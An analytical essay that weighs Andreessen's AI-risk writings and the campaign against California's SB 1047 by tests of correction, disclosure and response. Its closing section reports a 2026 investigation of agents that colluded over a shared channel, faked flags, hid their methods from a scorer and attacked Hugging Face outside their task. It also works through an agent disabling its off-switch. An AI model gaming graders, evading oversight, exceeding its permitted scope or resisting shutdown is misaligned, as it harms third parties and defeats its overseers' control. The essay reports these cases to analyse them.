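# Are industry dismissals of AI risk publicly accountable? Andreessen's essays and the campaign against California's SB 1047

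## Who is dismissing AI risk, and in which texts?

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction, because people misuse it or lose control of it. Some of the most widely read arguments against taking that possibility seriously come from investors in AI companies. The best known of these investors is Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He published two relevant essays in 2023, and in 2024 his firm campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the most expensive AI models.

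### The disagreement among researchers

People who know the technology well disagree widely about how large the risk is. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work on the neural networks behind today's AI, are worried. In August 2024 they joined the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig in warning California's leaders of severe risks from the next generation of AI if companies develop it without enough care and oversight (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). Some current and former employees of leading AI companies go further. Their statement, which opens the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), lists dangers from entrenched inequality to "loss of control of autonomous AI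 systems potentially resulting in human extinction". But Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has repeatedly called the extinction scenario far-fetched.

According to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, 70% of AI researchers in a recent survey wanted the field to give safety more priority, and 73% expressed "substantial" or "extreme" concern about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. These figures are second-hand, and they come from the office of the senator who wrote the bill, in a press release that does not name the survey. They also measure worry about misuse rather than estimates of how likely extinction is.

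### The investors

A venture capital firm invests other people's money in young businesses. The industry's trade body, NVCA, listed pension funds, endowments and foundations among the sources of that money in its *Request for Veto* (2024), and described the investments as high-risk and long-term. The firm pools these backers' commitments in a fund, buys shares in startups (its "portfolio companies"), and waits, often for about ten years, until the successful ones list on a stock exchange or are bought by a larger company.

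The firm charges its backers a yearly fee, typically around 2% of the fund, and keeps a share of the eventual profit, typically around 20%. At those rates, a $1 billion fund brings the firm $20 million a year in fees. If the fund later sells its shares for $3 billion, the firm also keeps $400 million of the $2 billion profit. Terms vary, but the largest sums usually come from the profit share, and a few very successful companies tend to produce most of it because many startups fail. A firm with many AI companies in its funds therefore gains when investors expect AI to do well, and can lose when a new law makes those companies more expensive to run.

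Andreessen helped write Mosaic, which Shin (2023) describes as the first widely used web browser, and then co-founded the browser company Netscape. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz started the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, usually shortened to a16z. In August 2024, a16z (2024) wrote to the author of SB 1047 that it had more than $35 billion in committed capital and that its funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI development firms, including some that develop open-source models.

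Andreessen also has a long-standing reputation as an essayist. Introducing him in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson called him "a public intellectual of sorts" and named three of his essays as seminal: "Why Software Is Eating the World" (2011), "It's Time to Build" and the first of the two AI texts discussed below. Thompson said in the same introduction that he generally shared Andreessen's view of AI.

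Y Combinator, the other investor with a leading role in the story, is a startup accelerator run by Garry Tan. It admits very young companies in groups and gives them money and a few months of coaching in exchange for small stakes. About half of the companies it supports now work on AI, according to Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024).

### The two essays of 2023

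Marc Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World" on a16z's website on 6 June 2023. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, reported the same day that the essay was nearly 7,000 words long and that AI was core to many of the startups in which he invests. In May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate AI, and the European Union already had a draft AI Act. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, reported that Andreessen told Thompson he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels. With people demanding laws in that state of mind, he said, "I felt like I couldn't just let that continue".

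*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) uses "AI risk" more broadly than the definition above, to cover five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. Andreessen rejects the first four but accepts the last, misuse. He opposes new restrictions as the response to misuse and proposes enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence instead. Ten days later his firm released a podcast, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023), in which he discussed the same topics with Casado, one of his partners.

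"The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (Andreessen, 2023) followed on 16 October 2023. It consists mostly of short statements beginning "We believe" and covers markets, energy, population growth and national strength as well as AI. Andreessen claims that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and he lists "existential risk" first among the labels for what he calls a demoralization campaign against technology. A notice on each essay attributes the views to the individual and not to a16z, but the firm issued the 2024 letters in its own name.

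### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator who represents San Francisco, published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and introduced it in February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Action California and Encode Justice. A state law could have affected much of the industry, since by the governor's count 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California.

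The final text of the bill, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), where that computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. A model also counted as covered if someone made it by fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further to adapt it, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could reset the computing thresholds, though not the dollar amounts. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, wrote that no publicly released model had yet reached 10^26 operations and that only large laboratories would fall under the bill. a16z disputed the claim that only large laboratories would be covered.

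The duties turned on "critical harm". The term took in mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from an AI model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime, along with other harms of comparable gravity. Information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. A developer of a covered model would have had to:

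- protect the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut down the copies under its control, before training began;
- write a safety and security protocol, follow it, and publish a redacted version;
- test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and hold it back from release if the risk was unreasonable;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and send the state's Attorney General an annual statement of compliance with a senior officer's signature;
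- report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

The bill also protected employees who reported dangers, and it required operators of large computing clusters to check who was buying enough capacity to train a covered model. The Attorney General was mainly responsible for enforcement and could sue. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could be up to 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model just over the threshold, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million.

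The bill's text changed several times, so it matters which version a critic was describing. Wiener added the $100 million floor after hearing from startups. In mid-August an Assembly committee amended the bill heavily, and the official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) record the differences. Earlier versions created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, to which developers would certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The final version dropped the division and the perjury clause. Lawmakers also brought the first audits forward from 2028 to 2026 and narrowed the ban on release from models that "can" cause critical harm to models that "will".

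The Senate first passed the bill in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1 (Fortune, 2024), and the public fight intensified after that. In June, Y Combinator published an open letter against the bill with more than 140 signatories from AI startups (ITPro, *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*). a16z issued its own open letter, and its partner Anjney Midha argued against the bill in the a16z interview *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*. In a letter of 1 July, Wiener accused both firms of spreading inaccurate claims through letters, podcasts, social media posts and a website. a16z replied on 2 August.

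Outside venture capital, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Some members of Wiener's own party in Washington also opposed it. On 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Speaker of the Assembly that the amendments had improved the bill but that "substantial problems" remained in its basic design.

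The Assembly passed the final version on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate passed it on 29 August by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill picked out models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. He expressly disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". Wiener replied that the governor was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office had not offered this input while the bill could still be changed.

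### Science, opinion and lobbying

These texts contain three kinds of speech, and readers can easily judge one by the rules of another. A scientific claim describes how the world works and comes with enough method and data for others to check and perhaps refute it. Opinion writing argues for a view to general readers and normally mixes facts with predictions and values. Lobbying tries to influence a particular official decision, usually on behalf of someone with a stake in it.

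Andreessen's two essays are opinion writing. a16z's letter to Wiener and the trade body's veto request are lobbying, and so is the letter from Hinton, Bengio and their co-signatories, even though most of them are eminent scientists. All of these documents can still contain factual claims. When a16z argued that the bill would soon catch startups, it relied on an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year, a research finding that anyone can check. When Andreessen writes that AI "doesn't have goals", he makes a claim about how a class of machines works, in an essay meant to persuade. Some of the sharpest disputes over SB 1047 were about what the bill's wording meant, and a reader can often settle those by reading the bill.

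Three questions apply to all of these speakers, whichever kind of speech they were engaged in:

- **Correction:** when someone shows that a factual claim is wrong, does the speaker withdraw or amend it in public?
- **Disclosure:** does the speaker state, where they make the claim, what they stand to gain if people believe it?
- **Response:** does the speaker answer the substance of serious criticism, or ignore it, or attack the critic?

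Wiener, the groups that sponsored his bill and the researchers who endorsed it have to answer them too.

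## What standards can an investor's public commentary fairly be held to?

No professional body sets rules for investors who write essays, so the questions about correction, disclosure and response need some justification before anyone uses them to judge Andreessen or Wiener. Each question draws on earlier work on other problems. The philosopher Helen Longino asked what makes a scientific community's conclusions trustworthy. Elizabeth Anderson, also a philosopher, asked how citizens can judge experts whose work they cannot check, and Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, asked when an official really is accountable. Only some of what they ask makes sense for a single essayist.

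### Criticism within a community

Longino starts from a gap between evidence and theory. Data may show that two things go together, while a theory usually states that one causes the other, and only a background assumption connects them. Suppose a town restricts building in flood zones and permits for new houses fall the next year. That is evidence that the rule stopped people building, provided nothing else changed, such as interest rates. People often make assumptions like this without noticing, so a writer's politics or financial hopes can enter reasoning that looks purely factual. Longino's remedy is criticism from people who do not share the assumption. Longino (1996), in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, lists four conditions that a community has to meet for such criticism to work:

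- Venues: there are public forums where people can criticise evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
- Uptake: the community does more than put up with dissent, and its beliefs change over time in response to criticism.
- Public standards: members and outsiders can appeal to known standards when they evaluate a claim, and can criticise the standards too.
- Equality of intellectual authority: agreement comes from a discussion that includes all relevant perspectives, and political or economic power does not produce it.

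The equality Longino describes in *How Values Can Be Good for Science* is "tempered equality", because a person's record and training still affect how much say they have on a given matter. Public standards also limit the criticism a community must address to criticism that bears on its own goals. Anyone who professes a standard, even implicitly, can be judged by it, including by people outside their community. This applies to Andreessen, whose manifesto professes belief in the scientific method and free discourse.

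Venues and equality do not apply to a single writer because they describe how a community is organised. An essayist can turn down a debate but cannot create or end public debate alone. Uptake applies in part. Rolin (2021), in *Tensions Among Ideals*, distinguishes norms for individual scientists from norms for scientific communities, and places Longino's four conditions among the latter. Rolin also recounts the philosopher Philip Kitcher's argument that a scientific community can do better when some members pursue a theory that most of their colleagues think inferior, since nobody knows in advance which line of work will succeed. A person who refuses to change his mind can therefore still be useful to a group that is willing to change its own.

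It would be unfair to demand that Andreessen give up his view of AI risk because eminent researchers reject it, but critics can ask an individual to answer their criticism. Longino describes uptake as "response and change". An essayist can be held fully to the first requirement, but has to change a particular factual claim only when someone has shown it to be wrong. Even among scientists, Longino does not require people to abandon an assumption merely because a critic has shown that it lacks firm support, though they must admit this and hold the assumption with less confidence.

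### Judging a speaker from outside

Readers of an essay about AI usually cannot assess its technical reasoning directly, and most citizens have the same problem with the technical reasoning behind public policy. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Anderson (2011) argues that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can instead assess the people doing the reasoning. Using global warming as her worked example, she proposes judging speakers by their expertise, their honesty and their "epistemic responsibility" (how they treat objections and evidence), and then looking for a consensus among those who do well.

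Anderson ranks expertise from laypeople at the bottom, through people with a science degree in a distant field, to active researchers in the field and then its leaders at the top. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun would all rank near the top for AI, and they disagree with one another. Anderson advises suspending judgment where experts have not converged, so her ranking and her search for consensus settle much less about AI risk than about the climate. They also fit the fight over SB 1047 badly, because many of the claims there were about startup finance, which an investor may know better than a neural network researcher, or about the meaning of a statute, which a lawyer may know better than either.

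Her criteria for honesty and responsibility are more useful here. Anderson lists several signs that should lower a reader's trust in a speaker's honesty:

- money from people with a stake in getting others to believe the claim;
- plagiarism or fabricated data;
- repeated citation of research that does not support the claim;
- persistent misrepresentation of opponents, or false accusations that they are dishonest.

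Some of Anderson's marks of irresponsibility apply only to researchers, such as avoiding peer review or refusing to share data without good reason. Another, "dialogic irrationality," applies to anybody who argues in public. It means repeating a claim that others have refuted without addressing the refutation.

She illustrates it with an exchange about evolution. A denialist asserts that there are no fossils of transitional forms between species. A palaeontologist replies by naming a series of fossils that runs from a four-legged land animal to modern toothed whales, in which the hind limbs gradually disappear and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The denialist then repeats the assertion. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can tell that this doesn't answer the palaeontologist. If the denialist had instead objected that two of the animals were reptiles, the listener could have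 recognised the objection as relevant without knowing whether it was true.

An observer can show dialogic irrationality from dated texts without settling the underlying dispute. The texts must include a claim, an objection that addresses it, and a later statement in which the speaker repeats the claim without responding to the objection.

The weakness is that a fluent speaker can keep producing replies that merely look like arguments. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that skill in answering opponents can be an indirect sign of expertise. *Intellectual Virtue Signaling and Nonexpert Credibility* points out that this skill cannot mean giving sound answers, since the layperson is assumed to be unable to tell which answers are sound. Other critics doubt that a high-school education prepares people to detect misconduct or survey a research literature, and add that people who already hold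 a mistaken opinion are likely to apply the criteria worst. These problems are serious when the dispute is about how neural networks behave, but matter much less when it is about whether a bill contains a certain clause, because the reader can check the text. Avitabile and Demichelis built on this part of Anderson's scheme in 2024, arguing that accounts of when the public should trust science are incomplete if they leave out epistemic responsibility.

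### Accountable to whom?

People often use "accountable" as praise, to mean something close to "responsible" or "open". Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates this sense, accountability as a virtue, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which someone can call a person to account. Bovens (2007), *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines the mechanism as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

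For Bovens, the forum to which someone answers can be a parliament, a court, an auditor or a single journalist. The consequences can be informal, such as having to answer for oneself in front of television cameras, or the collapse of European commissioner Edith Cresson's public image and career after allegations of nepotism and corruption. The forum does not have to punish anyone, but consequences must be possible. Bovens uses that possibility to distinguish calling someone to account from merely receiving information from them.

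SB 1047 would have created accountability of this kind for AI developers, with the Attorney General as the forum. But an investor who publishes an essay on his own firm's website chooses the subject and the timing, nobody can oblige him to explain himself, and no particular person is entitled to question him. Bovens explicitly excludes propaganda, information for the general public and monologues from this definition of accountability. He also thinks openness is not enough, because a speaker can publish everything without any forum examining it.

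An interview makes a speaker more accountable than an essay does, since the interviewer can press for answers, although a podcast produced by the speaker's own firm adds very little accountability. A lobbying letter adds more than an interview, because a senator can write back, a committee can ask for evidence, and a firm that misleads a legislator risks losing that legislator's trust on the next bill. By this measure a16z was more accountable for its letters on SB 1047 than Andreessen was for his two essays.

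Bovens devised his definition of accountability for people who exercise public authority, which a private essayist does not have. He also recognises "horizontal" accountability, in which an organisation accounts for itself to the public voluntarily, usually from a sense of moral obligation. He is cautious about it because it often lacks any possibility of judgment or sanction. Still, voluntary accountability is the most that anyone can expect of an investor's essay.

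Bovens also describes a "problem of many hands", in which outsiders often cannot tell who within an organisation did what, and so have to decide whether to hold the organisation or the individual to account. In a16z's case this is fairly easy to decide from the published texts. Andreessen answers for the two essays, the firm for its letters, and a partner for any claim they made in an interview.

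The three tests concern accountability as a virtue, meaning conduct that an observer can grade from public texts. Whether any forum could impose consequences on the speaker is a separate question, because a speaker might correct every error without being forced to, or correct none despite press scrutiny.

### What journalists ask of themselves

Journalism is the trade closest to essay writing that has written rules on these points. The US Society of Professional Journalists tells its members to "acknowledge mistakes and correct them promptly and prominently", to respond quickly to questions about accuracy and to explain their corrections clearly. According to iMediaEthics' *New Ethics Code for U.S. Society of Professional Journalists*, members should also avoid real or perceived conflicts of interest and fully disclose any they cannot avoid.

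An investor cannot follow the rule about avoiding conflicts of interest. If people with shares in technology companies had to stay out of arguments about technology, the public would hear less from some of those who know the industry best. Disclosure is fair to ask for because it takes only a sentence or two. Asking for prominent corrections is just as fair, at least when the writer controls the website where the mistake appeared. The SPJ has no authority over Andreessen, and its code is voluntary even for reporters, but the code describes good practice as seen by people who publish under deadline, argue with their subjects and often get things wrong.

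### The three tests and their grades

| Test | When it applies | What an observer may find |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Someone has publicly shown that a checkable factual claim is wrong | The speaker repeats the claim; quietly drops it; or openly withdraws or amends it |
| Disclosure | The speaker stands to gain or lose by what readers believe | The speaker states nothing; gives a general notice; or states the specific interest beside the claim |
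| Response | A serious critic has published an objection to a central claim | The speaker stays silent; attacks the critic's motives; or answers the argument |

The correction test applies to claims of fact, not values, and to predictions only once the predicted date or event has arrived. Much of the SB 1047 debate is therefore outside its scope, because the governor vetoed the bill and nobody will observe whether it would have driven startups out of California. The test still covers claims about the bill's wording, but these should be checked against the text at the time they were made. An objection to the perjury clause was accurate in June 2024 but out of date after the August amendments.

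An open withdrawal has to appear where readers of the original could find it, ideally on the same page. Changing the page without a note counts as quietly dropping the claim. That is better than repeating the claim, since new readers no longer see the error, but people who read the first version never learn that it was mistaken.

The top grade for disclosure requires speakers to state what they own and how the proposal would affect it. Readers of an essay on an investment firm's website can usually see that the author works there, which is useful, but not which companies the firm holds or whether a law would raise those companies' costs. A general notice that the firm may have investments in companies mentioned on the site discloses more than the author's affiliation but less than the top grade requires. Placement also matters, because a notice at the foot of a website is lost when people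 quote or repost the essay.

The grades for response can't be strictly ranked, because silence can be innocent. A well-known writer may face thousands of objections, many of them poor, and Longino's limit is a sensible guide, since it calls for answers only to criticism that bears on what the writer set out to show. A writer may also have good reasons to refuse an argument. Aird (2025) points out in *On the Perils of Engaging* that engaging with a challenge may create risks for onlookers. Silence therefore counts against a speaker only when the objection was serious, was about a central claim and very probably reached them.

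Anderson treats a financial stake as a reason for caution, so pointing one out is legitimate. But a remark about someone's motives becomes a failure to respond when it replaces an answer to their argument. A speaker who insults a critic and then addresses the critic's argument has still responded.

### An invented case

The council of a river town proposes that new houses in the mapped flood zone must have their floors a metre above the expected flood level. A property developer argues against the rule in the local newspaper. He says that it would ban building on a third of the town, that permits fell by half in the next town after it passed the same rule, and that a town that is afraid of water will never grow. A week later a hydrologist replies in the same newspaper that the rule bans nothing, since builders only have to raise the floors, and that the flood zone covers 11% of the town.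 She adds that permits fell by almost half in nearby towns with no such rule, in a year when mortgage rates doubled.

The developer's claim about a third of the town is plainly wrong, as anyone can confirm from the map and the text of the rule. If he uses the same figure at a council hearing the next month, he has repeated a refuted claim. If he talks only about costs, he has quietly dropped the claim. He would withdraw it openly by having the newspaper add a note to his article saying that the zone covers 11% of the town and that the rule allows building there.

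The sentence about fear of water is opinion, so there is nothing in it to correct. The permits are harder to deal with because his number is right. The hydrologist disputes his assumption that the rule caused the fall, so he owes her an answer but not a withdrawal. Replying that permits soon recovered in the towns without the rule but never did in the town next door would count as an answer, because it addresses her argument. Ignoring her or writing that she lives off government grants would not. The reply would still count if its figures later turned out to be wrong, though the correction test would then apply to them.

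Now suppose his company owns land for 300 houses inside the zone, and raising the floors would cost $15,000 a house, or $4.5 million in all. If the newspaper describes him as "a local businessman", he has disclosed nothing useful, and "the author works in property" is only a general notice. He could disclose the interest specifically in one sentence by writing that his company plans 300 houses in the zone and expects the rule to cost it about $4.5 million.

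The hydrologist is subject to the same tests. If she runs a consultancy that the council pays to draw its flood maps, she should say so in her reply. If she wrote that the last flood damaged 400 homes when the insurance records show 140, she should correct the figure, even though the developer's conduct was worse.

### Objections

Opinion writing is subject to some norms of argument, though fewer than science is. Nobody expects an essayist to submit to peer review, share data or give the other side equal space, and advocates are expected to argue one side hard, so the tests leave out most of what Longino and Anderson ask of researchers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) traces the modern case for critical discussion back to John Stuart Mill, who made it in a political essay, *On Liberty*, and meant it to apply to any kind of truth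 claim. Mill's reason was that people are fallible, and essayists are as fallible as anyone. Newspapers also print corrections to their opinion pages as well as to their news.

The comparison with advocates also works against the essayist in one respect. A lawyer can safely be one-sided because an opposing lawyer is present, a judge can interrupt, and there is a penalty for knowingly misleading the court. An essay on a firm's website has none of these safeguards. Any checking depends on critics who write elsewhere and on whether the essayist takes notice of them. The three tests do not restrict anyone's freedom to publish. Andreessen has every right to ignore them, and readers can take that into account when deciding how far to rely on him.

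A speaker can fail every test and still be right. Suppose, in the flood rule example, that an unraised house has a 1% chance of flooding each year and a flood does $50,000 of damage. Raising the floor then saves about $500 a year on average. At a 4% annual discount rate, saving $500 a year forever is worth $12,500 today ($500 divided by 0.04), which is less than the $15,000 that the higher floor costs. On those numbers the developer is right that the rule costs buyers more than it saves them in damage, even if he hid his interest, repeated the false figure and insulted the hydrologist. A frank and courteous speaker could also be wrong. A poor grade for Andreessen is therefore no evidence that the danger from AI is real, and judging whether the extinction scenario is far-fetched requires examining the arguments about AI.

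Grades do help with claims that a reader has no time to check. A speaker who regularly withdraws errors has kept the remaining claims after hearing the objections. If a speaker never withdraws anything, the reader cannot tell refuted claims from sound ones, and has to check each of them or discount them all.

It is also hard to prove that someone never corrected a claim, because people can correct themselves in a podcast, a reply on social media or a talk that nobody transcribed. An unsuccessful search is stronger evidence if it was likely to find any correction that existed. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a correction exists. If the search would find 90% of such corrections and turns up nothing, the chance falls to about 2% (0.02 out of 0.82). If it would find only half of them, the chance falls to about 11% (0.10 out of 0.90), and it would be rash to accuse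 anyone of failing to correct a claim on that basis.

The strongest evidence that a speaker failed to correct a claim is a repetition dated after the refutation, because an observer can quote it. It is harder to show that a speaker quietly dropped a claim, since they must at least have returned to the subject and left the claim out. If they never mention the subject again, an observer can say only that the original text remains uncorrected, if it does. It is fair to give some weight to whether the original page was corrected, because that is an obvious place to tell readers about a mistake.

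The last objection is about fairness, because it is easy to collect the worst sentences of people one disagrees with and hold only those people to a strict standard. The SPJ's rule that journalists should keep to the standards they expect of others is also reasonable for critics of AI companies. People who warn about AI can have interests of their own: a charity may depend on donors who fear a catastrophe, a researcher may have built a reputation on the warning, and a senator wants his bill to pass. These interests usually involve less money than a venture capital firm's, but people should still disclose them. The response test also applies to critics who dismiss an argument about startup costs because an investor made it. Even if they are right about the motive, they still have to address the costs.

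## What does "Why AI Will Save the World" argue, and does it hold up?

Andreessen starts "Why AI Will Save the World" with the benefits. He writes that human intelligence improves almost every outcome in life, and that AI will extend it by giving every child a tutor and every scientist, artist and military commander an assistant. He regards the public alarm about AI as a moral panic, though he concedes that a panic can grow out of a legitimate concern. He then responds to five fears about AI one at a time.

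Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar, posted an annotated copy of the essay and called the whole thing a "bait-and-switch con". Like Andreessen, he sees no "plausible scenario in which AI kills us all", but he complains that Andreessen never gives a good reason for dismissing that fear.

### Society, jobs and inequality

Andreessen's strongest argument is about jobs. He says that people who expect AI to cause mass unemployment commit the "lump of labor fallacy", the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. If a machine cuts the price of a shirt from $40 to $25, the buyer has $15 left to spend on something else, and somebody has to produce that. Jacobs praises this passage for addressing the question, though he points out that technology does destroy particular jobs and that the new ones may be less satisfying.

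The argument is weaker in the extreme case Andreessen himself raises, where AI can do all existing human work. He predicts that prices would fall to almost nothing, that entrepreneurs would hire people and AI to meet the new demand, and that the cycle would repeat if AI took over those jobs too. But if machines can do each new job more cheaply than people, nothing in the argument guarantees that the extra spending goes to wages.

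On inequality, Andreessen says that the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to everybody, so its benefits spread. His example is Tesla, which began with an expensive sports car and moved on to cheaper models. That explains why products reach a mass market but doesn't show that wealth spreads too, since he adds that the strategy made Elon Musk the richest man in the world.

Andreessen's answer to the fear that AI will ruin society is mostly about speech. Because he has watched governments and activists press social media companies to remove content, he expects any framework for restricting AI's output to expand without limit. In the same passage he writes that AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", which is hard to reconcile with his calm about the first fear.

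### Extinction as a category error

Andreessen's case against extinction takes up about a page, and its steps are these:

1. AI is mathematics, code and computers, which people build, own, use and control.
2. Animals and humans have drives because billions of years of evolution prepared them to fight for survival. AI has no such history.
3. AI therefore has no wants or goals, "because it's not alive", and it will no more come alive than a toaster will.
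4. The idea that AI might decide to kill humanity is therefore a "category error".

A category error is a mistake about what kind of thing something is, such as asking what colour Tuesday is. Andreessen's claim is therefore much stronger than LeCun's view that extinction is far-fetched. If Andreessen is right, nobody needs to estimate a probability or run an experiment, because the fear makes no sense. But his claim is also easier to refute, since a single machine with goals would disprove the third step.

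### Does having goals require being alive?

The word "goal" can refer to something a creature feels, such as hunger or ambition. It can also describe behaviour, in which case a system has a goal if it keeps steering towards some outcome and changes its method when something gets in the way. A toaster has no goals in either sense, because it heats for two minutes whether or not there is bread in it. A chess program has one in the second sense. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was not alive, but it searched for another line of attack when Kasparov blocked one.

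Andreessen may well be right that AI feels nothing. That matters for some ethical questions but has little bearing on danger, because a machine can defeat people without having feelings, as one did when it beat Kasparov at chess.

His inference that AI has no goals because it did not evolve does not follow either. Evolution gave animals their drives, but other processes might produce goals too, and AI training resembles evolution in selecting behaviour by its results. To train a modern AI model, engineers first adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well. Then they set it tasks, score each attempt, and adjust the numbers again to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After many rounds the model does the sort of thing that scored well, including things the engineers never had in mind.

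The evolutionary point does count against the fear that AI will hate people or enjoy power, since AI did not evolve by competing for food and mates as animals did. But the worry that most researchers defend does not require hostility. Stuart Russell, who signed the 2024 letter to California's leaders, has long illustrated it with a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so preventing that helps it complete the errand.

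Suppose an agent, an AI model that carries out a many-step task on its own, scores 1 for finishing and 0 for failing, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its expected score is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch. An agent that always picks the option with the higher expected score will disable the switch unless doing so carries a penalty of more than 0.1. It does not need to fear death to do this. Real models do not calculate this neatly, and designers can add the penalty if they think of it and can detect the act.

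*Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rejoinder on the website of Point Nine, another venture capital firm, also criticizes Andreessen's sentence about goals. It jokes that the sentence might win a prize for cramming so many questionable assumptions into so few words, and complains that Andreessen says nothing else about the issue itself. That complaint is a little unfair, because he also gives the evolutionary argument and asks for a test.

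Jacobs found a contradiction in the essay. Early on, Andreessen promises every child a tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate", with "the machine version of infinite love", but a few pages later he says AI is only code and wants nothing. Jacobs correctly predicted that the essay would never explain how a machine could have every human virtue and no human vice.

Andreessen could reasonably reply that he means only that AI behaves compassionately, whatever goes on inside it. His evidence is about behaviour, since he cites a news report that chatbots showed more empathy than doctors when answering patients' questions. But by the same standard, a machine that persistently pursues an outcome counts as having a goal.

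### How much do people control?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Andreessen earlier in 2023, published a reply that June titled "Contra Marc Andreessen on AI". He most directly disputed the first step, that people own and control AI. He agreed with much of the essay, including that people exaggerate the risks from misinformation and inequality, that careless regulation could easily do more harm than good, and that it would be bad for China to overtake the United States in AI. But he rejected Andreessen's dismissal of the worry that developers may fail to control their models, especially as those models reach and exceed human ability. Engineers train a large model instead of writing its behaviour line by line, as they would for ordinary software, and they understand little about how the resulting numbers produce that behaviour. Saying that people control AI because it is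 code therefore assumes what is in dispute.

Jacobs made a similar point with an example from the time. Chatbots invented court judgments and insisted that they were real, though no engineer had designed them to do so. This shows that makers could not fully predict their products, but not that the products had goals, since a model can make up a case without planning to deceive anyone.

"Control" can mean owning a system, being able to switch it off, or knowing in advance what it will do. A company can have the first two without the third, as an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows. Two staff members from the independent evaluator METR and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying the incident. The account below comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

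OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", data proving the break-in. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them began leaving each other messages through a shared software service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

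They soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in. In their written reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject improperly obtained flags, but OpenAI's setup had no such check. Hundreds of agents spent the following days trying to replace the target programs, alter the records or learn how the scorer worked. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the others.

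About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, mainly to look for clues about the scorer rather than for answers. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for some hours, more than 90% took part, although they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. At least one agent judged another's plan malicious and stayed out, according to the LessWrong posting of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

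Judged by their behaviour, the agents were, beyond reasonable doubt, pursuing a goal. They kept trying to get a passing score and changed their methods each time one failed. They split the work and tried to hide what they were doing from the scorer. OpenAI owned them throughout, and nobody at the company had asked for an attack on another firm. Andreessen could answer that people had set the task, so no machine had developed "a mind of its own". People did set the task, but they didn't ask for the break-in, and in step 3 of his argument Andreessen denies that a machine has any goals at all.

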